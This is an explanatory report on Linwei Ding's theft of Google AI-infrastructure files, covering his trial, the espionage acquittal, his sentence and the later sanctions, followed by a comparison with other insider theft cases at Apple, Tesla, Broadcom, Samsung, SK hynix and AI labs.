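The Wire China reports that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding forwarded the charged files to anyone or opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors did show that he had told investors he could reproduce Google's platform. But Zhisuan had only two full-time employees and one part-time employee, and no evidence at the trial showed that it had built such a platform.

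Some information about Google's technology may have reached China through a demonstration video that Ding uploaded to his private account in August 2023. He made it visible to anyone with the link, and three days later an executive at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme he had applied to, watched it. Prosecutors said the video showed Ding explaining technology that Google had built. A short product demonstration would convey far less than the design documents, but it means that "no evidence of transfer" applies only to the charged files, not to everything Ding knew. He could also have described the files' contents in conversation, which would leave no record of a file transfer.

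### Why Google did not notice

Google's security software recorded the uploads as they happened but did not flag them. Ding copied text and images into his own notes and uploaded those, so the original files never left the network. A member of Google's security team testified that the copies lacked details, such as the author's identity and the internal folder, that the monitoring software used to recognise company documents. The volume of data also made the pattern harder for a person to spot, because the software that tracks uploads and downloads on company devices records about six million events a day.

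Google also had a system meant to raise an alert if an employee's badge and network connection appeared in different places. In December 2023, while Ding was in China, his former intern swiped Ding's badge at the office at his request. Google did not flag the mismatch with his laptop's location. The intern testified that colleagues often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring office attendance, so the badge records were probably unreliable for many other employees.

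The software caught Ding once, in early December, when it flagged 66 files he had uploaded to a second private account. Some contained information about Google employees. An investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video on December 8. Ding said he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and Fuller closed the case without learning of the 14,000 pages. Google's logs already contained evidence of the earlier uploads, but its investigators did not find it until three weeks later.

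Google investigated Ding because someone outside the company told it about a presentation he had given to investors in Beijing in November. The source of the tip is unknown. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence intelligence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's work against insider threats "horrific". Even one of the world's largest technology companies needed an outsider's help to find 1,255 copied documents, so other employees may well have taken files without anyone noticing, and those cases won't be prosecuted.

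The tip came shortly before Ding was due to leave for Beijing. He had resigned on December 26 and held a one-way ticket for January 7, 2024. FBI agents searched his home and seized his devices on January 6.

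## Why Ding's theft convictions stood and his espionage convictions fell

The theft and espionage charges against Ding covered the same files, but only the espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew the theft would benefit the Chinese government or a body tied to it. Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft verdicts and threw out the espionage verdicts, largely because of the order of Ding's actions.

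### The uploads and the job at Rongshu

Ding was looking for work in China well before the first upload. According to The Wire China, he began writing to a recruiter, Julian Li, in August 2020, and by early 2022 Li had put him in touch with six Chinese companies. One of them, Meituan, turned him down because he had too little experience developing GPUs.

In April 2022 Li passed along an invitation to Ding from Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a data security and encryption start-up. Yuan wanted a chief technology officer. He and Ding spoke by video in May, and Ding made his first upload on May 21. In June Yuan formally offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month, about $14,000. Ding accepted but stayed at Google.

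That August, Yuan asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Moma, Google's internal document site, but Ding preferred to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding replied that the documents were confidential but that a person's knowledge was not, once they had left the job. American law similarly distinguishes an employer's secrets from an engineer's skill, so it is hard to believe that Ding thought he was free to keep the documents.

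According to prosecutors' allegations reported in Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*, Ding was in China from October 29, 2022 to March 25, 2023, meeting investors for Rongshu, of which he owned 20%. OpenAI released ChatGPT during his stay, and he and Yuan turned the company towards AI. By February they planned to buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer that could train a language model. In March they hired consultants to raise money and named the project Zhisuan, which means "smart computing". In their pitch, they sought $5 million to $8 million for a cluster management system and credited Ding with leading the design of Google's accelerator.

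In April 2023 the consultants arranged meetings with three venture-capital firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia Capital China and Sinovation Ventures. None invested. Sinovation wanted a deeper explanation of how the system would work before judging whether the plan was feasible. According to Bloomberg Government, prosecutor Molly Priedeman said in closing arguments that Ding uploaded more Google documents when potential investors asked for technical details. The last charged upload was on April 17. Later that month Ding resigned from Rongshu, and he and Yuan seem to have stopped working together.

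### State-linked partners in autumn 2023

Ding next applied to MiraclePlus, the start-up programme whose executive watched his demonstration video. Lu Qi, who once ran Microsoft's search engine Bing, founded the programme in 2019. It invests $300,000 in each company it accepts, in return for a 7% stake.

Prosecutors said Ding lied to get into the MiraclePlus programme. As a reference he named a Google vice president he had never met, and gave an email address he had created himself. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to ask for a call, the account holder agreed, and the next day Ding downloaded a voice-changing program. It is unclear whether the call took place. He joined at the end of August.

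In October Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Over the next four weeks he and his staff travelled around China looking for business partners, several of which had ties to the state:

- Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing power if Lu took part in the company, Ding told Lu in early November.
- Officials at Mingyue Lake High-Tech Zone, a government-sponsored development area in Chongqing, met Ding the next day.
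- A research institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology in Sichuan agreed to apply with Zhisuan for national, provincial and municipal research projects.

Ding signed the investment agreement with MiraclePlus on November 20. In his slides for its Demo Day in Beijing later that month, he described Google's computing platform and promised to "replicate and upgrade it" for Chinese conditions. He also named prospective customers, including the state-owned supercomputer company Sugon and a research institute of the telecoms operator China Mobile.

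Around early December Ding applied to a talent programme in Shanghai's Xuhui district, one of many Chinese government schemes that offer money, posts or facilities to researchers and founders from abroad. He wrote that he planned to build a large AI training platform in the city, "helping China to develop world class compute infrastructure capability". Later that month he downloaded the files named in the charges from his private account to his own laptop.

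Ding evidently worried about being caught. He told his part-time employee, Wang Fei, that he would not dare go back to the United States for some time. Wang compared their situation to that of Qian Xuesen, an engineer who left America in the 1950s and helped build China's first satellite. Ding laughed and asked to drop the subject. Fear of his employer or the police would explain both replies, so they are weak evidence of whether he wanted to serve the Chinese state.

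### The charges survive until trial

Ding's lawyers first tried to have the espionage charges dismissed. At a hearing on April 8, 2025, Chhabria said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. But he let the charges go ahead.

Two of the defence's arguments were about the law. The defence argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Like the Second Circuit in Xiaoqing Zheng's case, Chhabria found no such requirement in the statute. The defence also argued that Ding had never disclosed the secrets to anyone. Chhabria answered that the crime depends on what the thief intends or knows, so a person can be guilty without handing anything over.

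The third argument was that the indictment did not adequately allege an intent to benefit the Chinese government. Chhabria accepted one of the prosecution's theories and doubted the others. An internal memo described how Ding's company was marketing its services to public universities and municipal governments, which was enough to allege that he intended to serve government bodies directly. But Chhabria called it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the state merely because he knew of its AI policies and hoped to advance them. Prosecutors would have to prove that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government, as distinct from China as a country or his own finances.

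At the trial in January 2026, prosecutor Casey Boome told jurors that Ding stole to make himself rich and to help government-controlled organisations meet their AI goals. The defence replied that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. On January 29 the jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

### Why the theft verdicts stood

After the verdict, Ding's lawyers argued in one of two motions that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Chhabria rejected that claim in mid-June, Law360 reported. On June 29 he upheld the theft convictions. He wrote that the government had offered "overwhelming evidence" that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan during the uploads from May 2022 to April 2023, according to MLex.

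Ding could be convicted of theft even though Zhisuan did not legally exist during those months. The theft statute covers an intended benefit to anyone other than the owner, and he was already forming the company with a partner. Jurors also did not have to infer his earlier intentions from his later conduct, because Rongshu's job offer, the supercomputer plan and the April investor meetings all came before the last charged upload or within weeks of it.

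When FBI agents searched Ding's home in January 2024, he told them that he took confidential notes only for his career. A judge kept the interview from the jury because the agents had not read him his rights, even though he could reasonably have believed that he was not free to leave. The statement would have helped him little on the theft counts, since his career plan was to build a company on similar technology. It would have been more useful against the espionage counts, where his defence was mainly that his motive was selfish.

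### Why the espionage verdicts fell

Chhabria's main objection to the espionage verdicts, which he set out at two hearings in May and June 2026, had three premises:

1. The defendant must intend or know, at the time of the theft, that it will benefit a foreign government.
2. The theft that prosecutors argued to the jury ended in April 2023.
3. The evidence that Ding wanted to work with state bodies dated from September 2023 or later.

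If all three premises are true, the theft ended about five months before the first evidence of the required intent. Prosecutors accepted the first premise and tried to get around the other two.

Boome first argued for the prosecution that a reasonable jury could find that Ding was already planning his later partnership with state bodies as early as May 2022. Chhabria called this "too great a leap" at the May hearing, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets*. In June he said finding that intent in spring 2023 was a "real stretch", as Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported.

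The history of the business supports him. During the uploads, Ding was working with Yuan and asking venture-capital firms for money. He turned to Lingang and Chongqing only after that effort failed and he had started again without Yuan. He was selling much the same product throughout, and anyone who wants to build very large computing clusters in China might expect public customers. But that expectation would apply to almost any Chinese AI infrastructure company. If the expectation were enough, a theft for such a company would nearly always count as espionage, and prosecutors would not need evidence of what the particular thief had in mind.

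The prosecutors' second reply was that the crime was still going on in December 2023. By then Ding had met the state-linked bodies and applied to the talent programme, so on this argument he had the intent while he was committing the crime. In May, prosecutor Roland Chang called the uploads and the downloads "two separate instances of the same crime". In June, another prosecutor, Priedeman, described them as different means of committing one crime, with the "same scheme, same goal and continuing course of conduct".

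Chhabria said that each upload could be a separate theft because Ding took different information each time, but that in December Ding only moved files he had already stolen. The judge also told prosecutors that they had never asked the jury to treat the December download as a theft. In their closing argument, they had described copying that ended in April 2023. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said prosecutors could have fixed the problem with a few sentences at trial.

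The legal objection is disputable, because the espionage statute also covers unauthorised downloading and knowing possession of a stolen secret, and the US Department of Justice cited those provisions in its 2025 indictment. A person who keeps stolen files while planning to use them for a state-owned company seems to fit the wording on possession, even if they finished taking the files months earlier. The procedural objection is harder to answer, because a court cannot uphold a conviction on a theory that prosecutors never put to the jury.

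On August 20 Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him on reasons beyond timing. He found no indication that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in the government. By the last months of 2023, the evidence "merely suggested" an intent "to make money off the Chinese government". So the prosecution might have lost even if the December download had counted as a theft.

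Ding's incompetence also seems to have helped him. The judge described his conduct as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. In *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage*, the lawyers Adams and Brown (2026) conclude that timing and a defendant's ineptitude can both undermine proof of intent.

The passage about making money is hard to reconcile with Chhabria's 2025 ruling. A supplier who sells something useful to a government both makes money and benefits the government. If Zhisuan had built a working cluster for Lingang, a state-owned company would have gained computing power. Chhabria had also accepted that marketing to public bodies could support the charge, and that the charge did not require Ding to have disclosed any secrets.

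The difference may be that in 2025 Chhabria had to assume that prosecutors could prove what the indictment alleged, while at trial they had to prove it. They showed meetings, a cooperation agreement and a list of hoped-for customers, but no system that Zhisuan had delivered to a state body. Lingang's offer would have sent money and computing power to Zhisuan, at least at first. The timing in Zheng's case was easier for the government because he had already started his Chinese companies when he emailed GE's files to his nephew.

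### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Reports put his restitution at about $189,000 but differ on the fine. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) gives $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) gives $25,000. One figure probably has an extra or missing zero.

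Each theft count carried up to ten years, so the sentence was near the bottom of what the law allowed. It was also shorter than Zheng's 24 months and Hao Zhang's 18 months, both for offences under the espionage section.

The missing day may have been deliberate. Under American immigration law, a theft offence with a sentence of at least one year is an "aggravated felony", which makes deportation very hard to avoid. Ding is a Chinese national, and The Wire China noted after the verdict that he could lose his green card over a felony conviction. Taking off a day did not shorten his time in prison in practice, because federal prisoners earn time off for good conduct only on sentences of more than a year.

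Ding has appealed his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department has appealed the espionage acquittal, ABC News reported in October. The government can appeal the acquittal only because the jury had already found him guilty. If the appeals court sides with prosecutors, it can restore the jury's verdicts without a second trial. Prosecutors could not appeal Fujian Jinhua's acquittal because there was no guilty verdict to restore.

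The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* calls the standard for such an appeal demanding, but it favours the government in one respect. Appeals judges review the sufficiency of the evidence without deferring to the trial judge. They view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have convicted. Prosecutors must still find evidence that Ding had the required intent before the end of April 2023, or show that the jury considered a theft in December.

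### Sanctions on Zhisuan and its investor

On October 19, 2026, before the appeals were decided, the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which requires neither a conviction nor a link to a foreign state. They were Zhisuan, MiraclePlus's management company, two venture funds that it had set up in 2020 and 2022, and a partnership that the 2020 fund wholly owns, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

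The department said that Zhisuan had "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from, significant theft" of American trade secrets on or after January 5, 2023, the date the Act became law. It cited Ding's claims that his company could replicate Google's infrastructure. It tied MiraclePlus to Zhisuan by citing the seed money the programme had given the company in exchange for a stake.

The penalties are severe for at least the first of the two funds. The Treasury's entry for that fund, reproduced in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026), blocks all its property, prohibits all transactions with it except the import of goods, and restricts loans from American banks. China Money Network, however, describes the sanctions list as one for measures that do not block property. EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) reported that the government allowed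 certain transactions needed to wind down existing business until January 19, 2027.

China's commerce ministry protested the next day. It called the act "egregious", urged the United States to correct its "erroneous practice" and promised "necessary measures" without naming any. The ministry also said that China's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, a claim too broad for Ding's case to settle.

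The sanctions did not establish the connection to the Chinese state that prosecutors had failed to prove. They applied to companies that no American court had tried, and the public evidence supporting them is uneven. Ding had uploaded at least 55 of the 105 charged documents by July 2022, before the Act's starting date. Zhisuan was incorporated in October 2023, about six months after the last charged upload. It could hardly have taken part in the uploads as a company, so the case against it depends mainly on whether it benefited from them later.

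Ding, Zhisuan's founder, certainly knew where the files came from. Benefit is harder to show than knowledge, because no evidence at the trial indicated that the company had used the files to build anything. It did raise money by claiming that it could reproduce Google's platform. The files may have made that claim more credible to Ding, but investors could have believed it solely because of his job at Google.

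The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker still. Prosecutors portrayed the programme as a victim of Ding's deception, and it invested seven months after the last upload in the charges. MiraclePlus promoted his plan, and after Demo Day it published a biography that credited him with building a huge computing platform at Google. That is evidence that it knew what he was offering, but not that it knew he had stolen documents.

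The government may hold evidence about MiraclePlus that it has not published. At a criminal trial, prosecutors would have had to produce that evidence and prove what the investor knew. The sanctions took effect without either. They probably hurt MiraclePlus, which invests in a new class of start-ups twice a year, far more than they hurt a company with two full-time employees.

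## Other insider cases in chips, cars and AI labs

Prosecutors did not show that a Chinese company used the files Linwei Ding took from Google. The evidence that Chinese companies used taken technology is stronger in chip manufacturing, especially in South Korea, where courts have convicted former Samsung employees over a manufacturing recipe that reached a Chinese memory chip maker. In most of the American cases over self-driving cars, prosecutors traced the files only to the engineer's own devices.

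### Engineers leaving for Chinese car companies

Self-driving cars use AI to track nearby objects, decide when to yield or overtake, and choose a path. In 2018 and early 2019, three Apple engineers and one Tesla engineer left, or prepared to leave, for Chinese developers of such cars.

Xiaolang Zhang was a hardware engineer on Apple's car project. In April 2018, just after paternity leave, he told Apple that he wanted to be near his sick mother in China and planned to work for Xpeng, a Chinese maker of electric cars. According to Fortune (2022), Apple's security staff found that he had moved 24 gigabytes of data to his wife's laptop, including a 25-page document with schematics of a circuit board. Cameras had also recorded him taking circuit boards and a server from the laboratory. Federal agents arrested him at San Jose airport that July, before he could board a flight to China that he had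 booked at the last minute (NTD's *Chinese-Born Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Stealing Trade Secrets*).

Zhang pleaded guilty to one count of trade secret theft in 2022. In February 2024 Judge Edward Davila, who had also convicted Hao Zhang, sentenced the former Apple engineer to 120 days in prison, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Apple Engineer Sentenced to 4 Months for Trade Secrets Theft* (2024). He also had to pay Apple $146,984, as AppleInsider's *Stealing Apple trade secrets can get you 120 days in prison* reports. Xpeng said it had no sign that Zhang had passed it anything sensitive, according to Gizmodo. His plea agreement is sealed, so outsiders can't check what he admitted. Apple gave up on the car in February 2024, so there is no product by which to judge the schematics' value.

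Prosecutors charged a second Apple engineer, Jizhong Chen, in January 2019. They said he had thousands of Apple's documents and about a hundred photographs from inside its building, and that he had applied to a Chinese self-driving company. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported that Chen had pleaded not guilty. His case was still pending five years after he was charged, when NTD covered Zhang's sentence.

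The charges against Weibao Wang cover more of the technology. The US Department of Justice's *Former Apple Employee Charged With Theft Of Trade Secrets* lists six categories, including the project's entire source code and the software that plans the car's movements. In November 2017 Wang accepted a job with the American subsidiary of a Chinese company that was allegedly developing self-driving cars, but he didn't tell Apple for more than four months. The charges date most of the thefts to within two days of his last day at Apple, April 16, 2018. They date the source code theft to August 2016, fifteen months before he accepted the job, so the job probably doesn't explain that theft.

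When agents searched his home in June 2018, Wang told them he had no plans to travel, but he flew to Guangzhou that night. Prosecutors allege that he opened Apple's confidential files while working for his new employer. No car case comes closer to showing that the information was used, though opening a file doesn't prove that its contents went into a product. An American court is unlikely to test the allegation while he stays away. Just Auto reported after the indictment that he was still in China, and cited reports that he held an executive post.

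Tesla sued Guangzhi Cao in 2019, alleging that he had copied the source code of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, to a personal iCloud account before joining Xpeng. Cao acknowledged the uploads but denied stealing anything. Xpeng, which was not a defendant, also denied wrongdoing. Cao and Tesla settled in 2021, so no court decided whether any of the code had reached Xpeng.

### Broadcom's network chips

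Chip engineer Peter Kim admitted what investigators could not establish about Zhang or Cao. Kim worked at the American chipmaker Broadcom for more than twenty years, partly on its Trident chips, which direct traffic between machines in large data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Broadcom Engineer Sentenced To Eight Months In Prison*, he copied more than 500 files in the days before he left in July 2020. Less than two weeks later, he became director of design verification at a Chinese start-up that aimed to lead China's market for networking chips.

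Verification engineers test a chip design in simulation before a factory makes it, because an error found afterwards can cause months of delay. They need test plans, and Broadcom's were among the documents Kim took. He admitted that he repeatedly consulted Broadcom's secrets, including on his new work laptop, while writing test plans and architecture documents for the start-up. He also admitted knowing that the files could improve his work and so benefit the start-up.

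Stolen material therefore contributed to a Chinese start-up's design work, though Kim's admissions don't establish whether his managers knew or how much time it saved. He pleaded guilty to three of eighteen counts of theft, and a judge sentenced him to eight months in September 2022. A buyer of Ding's networking files would have been in a similar position, but the start-up already had a chip to design and an employee with two decades of experience who could apply the stolen material.

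### Samsung's recipe at CXMT

The best-documented use of stolen technology in this field involves dynamic random-access memory (DRAM), a computer's working memory. AI chips rely on high-bandwidth memory, which manufacturers build by stacking DRAM chips, so a company must make good DRAM before it can supply memory for AI.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) was founded in the Chinese city of Hefei in 2016. That year Samsung became the first company to develop an 18-nanometre DRAM process, after spending five years and 1.6 trillion won (about $1.1 billion at 2026 exchange rates). A document called a process recipe plan lists the roughly 600 manufacturing steps in order, with the machine and settings for each.

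Investigators found that a Samsung engineer named Park copied process information by hand onto 12 pages in September 2016, before he resigned, and he apparently took it out of the company in a notebook, according to *100% 삼성 것"... 중국 유명 반도체회사, 이런 식으로 제품 만들고 있다* (채, 2026), which relays reporting by the newspaper JoongAng Ilbo. Those pages may have helped a Chinese company more than the thousands Ding uploaded, because CXMT was about to build a factory where it could use the information.

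Several kinds of evidence indicate that it did follow them:

- CXMT's recipe had 536 steps at first and 615 after it hired a specialist in ion implantation, possibly Park himself, prosecutors told the Seoul High Court. The order of the steps hardly changed after that.
- In 2022, investigators searching a server in a separate case found a presentation file containing photographs of Samsung's recipe. The search concerned a former Samsung manager named Kim, who had been CXMT's first head of development.
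- In April 2026 the Seoul High Court found that Kim had illegally acquired Samsung's trade secrets and used them in China, as Asia Today's *Ex-Samsung manager gets 6 years, 4 months in chip leak case* reports.
- Another former Samsung employee, Jeon, testified that CXMT's leaders had planned from the start to take Samsung's recipe.

Jeon's testimony is the most detailed of these and the easiest to question. He spent 28 years at Samsung, where he estimated equipment costs, then did similar work at CXMT. Prosecutors said CXMT paid him about 2.9 billion won, or nearly $2 million, over six years (Yang, 2026, *Former Samsung Electronics researcher jailed for leaking chip technology to Chinese firm*). In April 2026, a court sentenced him to seven years in prison. He had denied the charges throughout that trial and confessed only on appeal.

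Jeon told the appeal court that CXMT had no research facilities when it started and no intention of developing the technology itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *CXMT planned to use stolen Samsung IP to develop its DRAM*. He said he became certain of this in 2018, when CXMT ordered the equipment for a whole production line at once, for 1.5 trillion won. In his view, no company would do that without a recipe it knew would work. This is an inference, though a reasonable one from someone who priced equipment for a living. Jeon also said that he had no experience of processes newer than 40 nanometres and knew nothing about the 18-nanometre one.

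He also changed his account of whether former Samsung engineers could reconstruct the recipe from memory, claiming at his first trial that they could and on appeal that they could not. The appeal judges cut his sentence to five years on October 22, 2026, partly because he was testifying in related trials and had not worked directly on development, according to 이 (2026), in *'CXMT 유출 혐의' 전직 삼성맨 2심 징역 5년 선고*. He therefore had an incentive to say what prosecutors wanted to hear, but the photographs and the verdict against Kim do not depend on his testimony.

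CXMT's precautions also suggest that some people there knew they had something to hide. Jeon confirmed that staff had a security guideline to assume Samsung and South Korea's intelligence service were always nearby. Anyone who was arrested or barred from travelling was to send four heart symbols on WeChat. Some Korean staff joined through a fertiliser company that CXMT had set up. However, a company that has stolen nothing may still hide its recruits from a litigious competitor.

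Most of the other defendants say they did not know that anyone had stolen the recipe. South Korean prosecutors indicted ten people in 2025, and several argue that former Samsung engineers developed the process by pooling their experience. CXMT did hire experienced Korean engineers, offering them at least twice their previous pay after tax, and some of them up to 3 billion won. Even if every defendant is convicted, it will be hard to tell how much CXMT gained from Park's notebook and how much from hiring people who had already built such factories.

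In 2023, seven years after Park copied his notes, CXMT became the fourth company in the world to mass-produce 18-nanometre DRAM. It might have taken much longer without the notes, but the delay shows how much work a company still has to do once it has the instructions, even with experienced staff and new equipment.

The research firm Counterpoint estimated that CXMT had 10% of the world's DRAM revenue by the second quarter of 2026. Prosecutors estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone, though that figure depends on how much CXMT would have sold without the recipe. South Korean authorities also said the leak helped lay the groundwork for China's development of high-bandwidth memory, Yang reports. That is plausible, since CXMT needed a DRAM process to start from, but the stolen recipe did not cover how to stack the chips.

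None of the convictions required proof that anyone meant to help the Chinese state. The charges fall under South Korea's laws on trade secrets and industrial technology, which give special protection to "national core technologies" such as Samsung's process. A new offence of spying for foreign countries took effect on September 13, 2026, but it covers state secrets and does not mention core technologies or foreign companies. 박 (2026), in *[기자수첩] 1조6000억 삼성 기술 中으로…산업스파이는 ‘간첩’일까* argues that the same leak might therefore not count as spying even today. A bill before the National Assembly would add core technologies and foreign companies to the offence and raise the minimum sentence from three years to ten.

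### SK hynix, TSMC and ASML

SK hynix, the other large Korean memory maker, has lost documents to departing employees at least twice. In one case, a Chinese national printed about 4,000 pages on solving manufacturing problems shortly before moving to Huawei in 2022. An appeal court sentenced her to five years in prison in May 2025, according to IANS's *Chinese ex-SK hynix worker sentenced to 5 years in prison*. Such records can save a competitor from repeating the same failures, and they are the closest written equivalent to engineers' tacit knowledge.

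Asia Business Daily's *Former SK hynix Employee Sentenced to 1 Year and 6 Months* reports that the second employee printed and photographed secrets to strengthen his job applications. The files concerned image sensors, the chips that capture pictures in cameras, and the companies he approached included Huawei's chip unit, HiSilicon (Wang, 2026, *Ex-SK Hynix employee gets 18 months for leaking chip secrets*). The Seoul High Court upheld his 18-month sentence in August 2026. Because he used the secrets to show what he knew, a Chinese employer could have seen them without hiring him.

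At a third Korean company, researchers who had missed a promotion planned a joint venture with a Chinese firm. In June 2026, an appeal court sentenced the main offender to two and a half years in prison and also jailed accomplices who had earlier received probation, according to Asia Business Daily's *Researchers Who Leaked Semiconductor Technology to China After Missing Promotion*.

In 2009 a Californian jury found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had misused trade secrets from TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips. SMIC settled by agreeing to pay TSMC $200 million and give it a stake in SMIC. SMIC now makes Huawei's AI chips, but on processes several generations newer than those in the lawsuit, so the verdict doesn't show that today's chips depend on TSMC's secrets. In a more recent case unrelated to China, Taiwanese prosecutors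 charged three engineers in August 2025 with taking data on TSMC's most advanced process to help Tokyo Electron, a Japanese equipment supplier.

ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest patterns on chips. In 2019 a Californian court ordered XTAL, a start-up founded by former employees of an ASML subsidiary, to pay ASML $845 million for stealing software that corrects those patterns. XTAL had links to a Beijing company, Dongfang Jingyuan, but ASML rejected press reports of a Chinese state conspiracy and said the former employees wanted to sell a competing product to one of ASML's existing customers. In 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former ASML engineer to three years for passing chip-making information to Russia.

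### AI laboratories

Of these cases, Ding's is the closest to a theft from a leading AI developer for China, but it concerned data centres rather than models. Two other disputes involve labs that build AI models, but neither has a known connection to China.

In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models, alleging that he had copied confidential files before resigning to join OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI there. The suit concerns the same kind of conduct as the Apple cases, but the alleged beneficiary was an American competitor, and xAI did not claim that a foreign government or company was involved.

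The US Department of Justice has charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who joined OpenAI in July 2025, with intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison (*Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI*, 2026). Prosecutors say he hid a recorder in a room where executives met, plugging it into a USB port behind a television. Staff found it on September 30, 2026. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial begins on January 20, 2027 before Vince Chhabria, the judge in Ding's case (Constantin, *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January*, 2026).

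Prosecutors have alleged a foreign link but have not charged him with espionage. They say he was often in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official bought the plane tickets on which his wife and son left the country in October (CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that in late November prosecutors alleged he was affiliated with the Saudi government. They also said he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones. OpenAI had earlier said it found no proof that he took source code or customer data. Both the prosecutors' claim about the files and OpenAI's statement could be true, since a laboratory has other secrets, including the plans its executives discuss in meetings.

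The small number of public charges is weak evidence that nobody has stolen models or training methods for China. The Justice Department announced Wang's indictment nearly five years after agents searched his home, and Korean investigators found the photographs of Samsung's recipe six years after Park copied it. With a similar delay, a theft from an AI laboratory in 2025 might not become public until the end of the decade.

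### The cases compared

The table lists the cases with a named or identifiable insider or recipient. Where a court has not ruled, the entries describe allegations.

| Insider or company | Material | Intended recipient | Did it arrive? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaolang Zhang, Apple | Circuit-board schematics | Xpeng | No evidence; Xpeng denied it | 120 days |
| Jizhong Chen, Apple | Documents and photographs | Chinese self-driving company | Not established | Pending in February 2024 |
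| Weibao Wang, Apple | Self-driving source code and designs | US subsidiary of a Chinese company | Allegedly opened files while employed there | Indicted; left for China |
| Guangzhi Cao, Tesla | Autopilot source code | Xpeng | Not established; Xpeng denied wrongdoing | Civil settlement |
| Peter Kim, Broadcom | Network-chip designs and test plans | Chinese start-up | Yes; he used them at work | 8 months |
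| Kim, Samsung | DRAM process | CXMT | Yes, the court found | 6 years 4 months |
| Jeon, Samsung | DRAM process | CXMT | Yes, by his own testimony | 5 years |
| SK hynix employee | 4,000 pages on manufacturing problems | Huawei | Employee moved there; use unclear | 5 years |
| SK hynix job applicant | Image-sensor secrets | HiSilicon and others | Leaked during job search; use unclear | 18 months |
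| SMIC | TSMC's chip processes | SMIC | Yes, the jury found | $200 million and shares |
| XTAL | ASML subsidiary's software | XTAL | Yes, the court found | $845 million judgment |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | Confidential files | OpenAI | Not established | Temporary court order |
| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Recordings and files | Unclear; alleged Saudi link | Not established | Trial in January 2027 |

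Companies were the intended recipients in every case except possibly Alfozan's. The Chinese state may still have had a role, since the city government of Hefei was one of CXMT's early backers. Courts have punished insiders more often than the companies that stood to benefit, but SMIC and XTAL are not the only exceptions. In November 2026 a Brooklyn jury convicted Huawei and three subsidiaries on ten of twelve counts, including trade-secret theft (Betz, 2026, *Federal jury convicts Huawei of stealing US trade secrets, violating Iran sanctions*). The indictment concerned older telecoms technology such as router software.

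Nearly all the insiders wanted a better job or a business of their own, though the way companies catch people probably exaggerates this pattern. Apple examined Zhang's activity after he said he was leaving, and Wang's after he had left. An employee who stays for years while passing files to an outsider gives the employer no such reason to look, so the known cases may underrepresent people working for an intelligence service.

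Prison terms range from 120 days to six years and four months, and much of the difference is between countries. Zhang, Peter Kim and Ding each received less than a year in the United States, while the Samsung and SK hynix employees received at least 18 months in South Korea. The Samsung defendants had helped a competitor reach mass production, so their longer sentences may partly reflect greater harm. Harm can't fully explain the gap, however, because the employee who went to Huawei received five years without comparable public evidence that the information was used.

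Chip-making cases provide the clearest evidence that stolen technology was used, partly because of the technology itself. A factory has to write down its recipe and keep using it for years, which leaves investigators something to compare with the original. DRAM processes also stay commercially valuable for a long time. CXMT could still profit in 2023 from a process that Samsung had developed in 2016. AI developers constantly rewrite their software, so stolen code or methods would lose their value sooner and be harder to trace.

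## Government warnings about Chinese spying on AI companies

Western security agencies have warned for years that China's intelligence services recruit people with access to secrets, and by 2022 they were naming AI among the technologies at risk. Most of their evidence is classified, so outsiders have to judge the warnings by how specific they are and by the few cases where evidence has become public.

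### The FBI's case numbers

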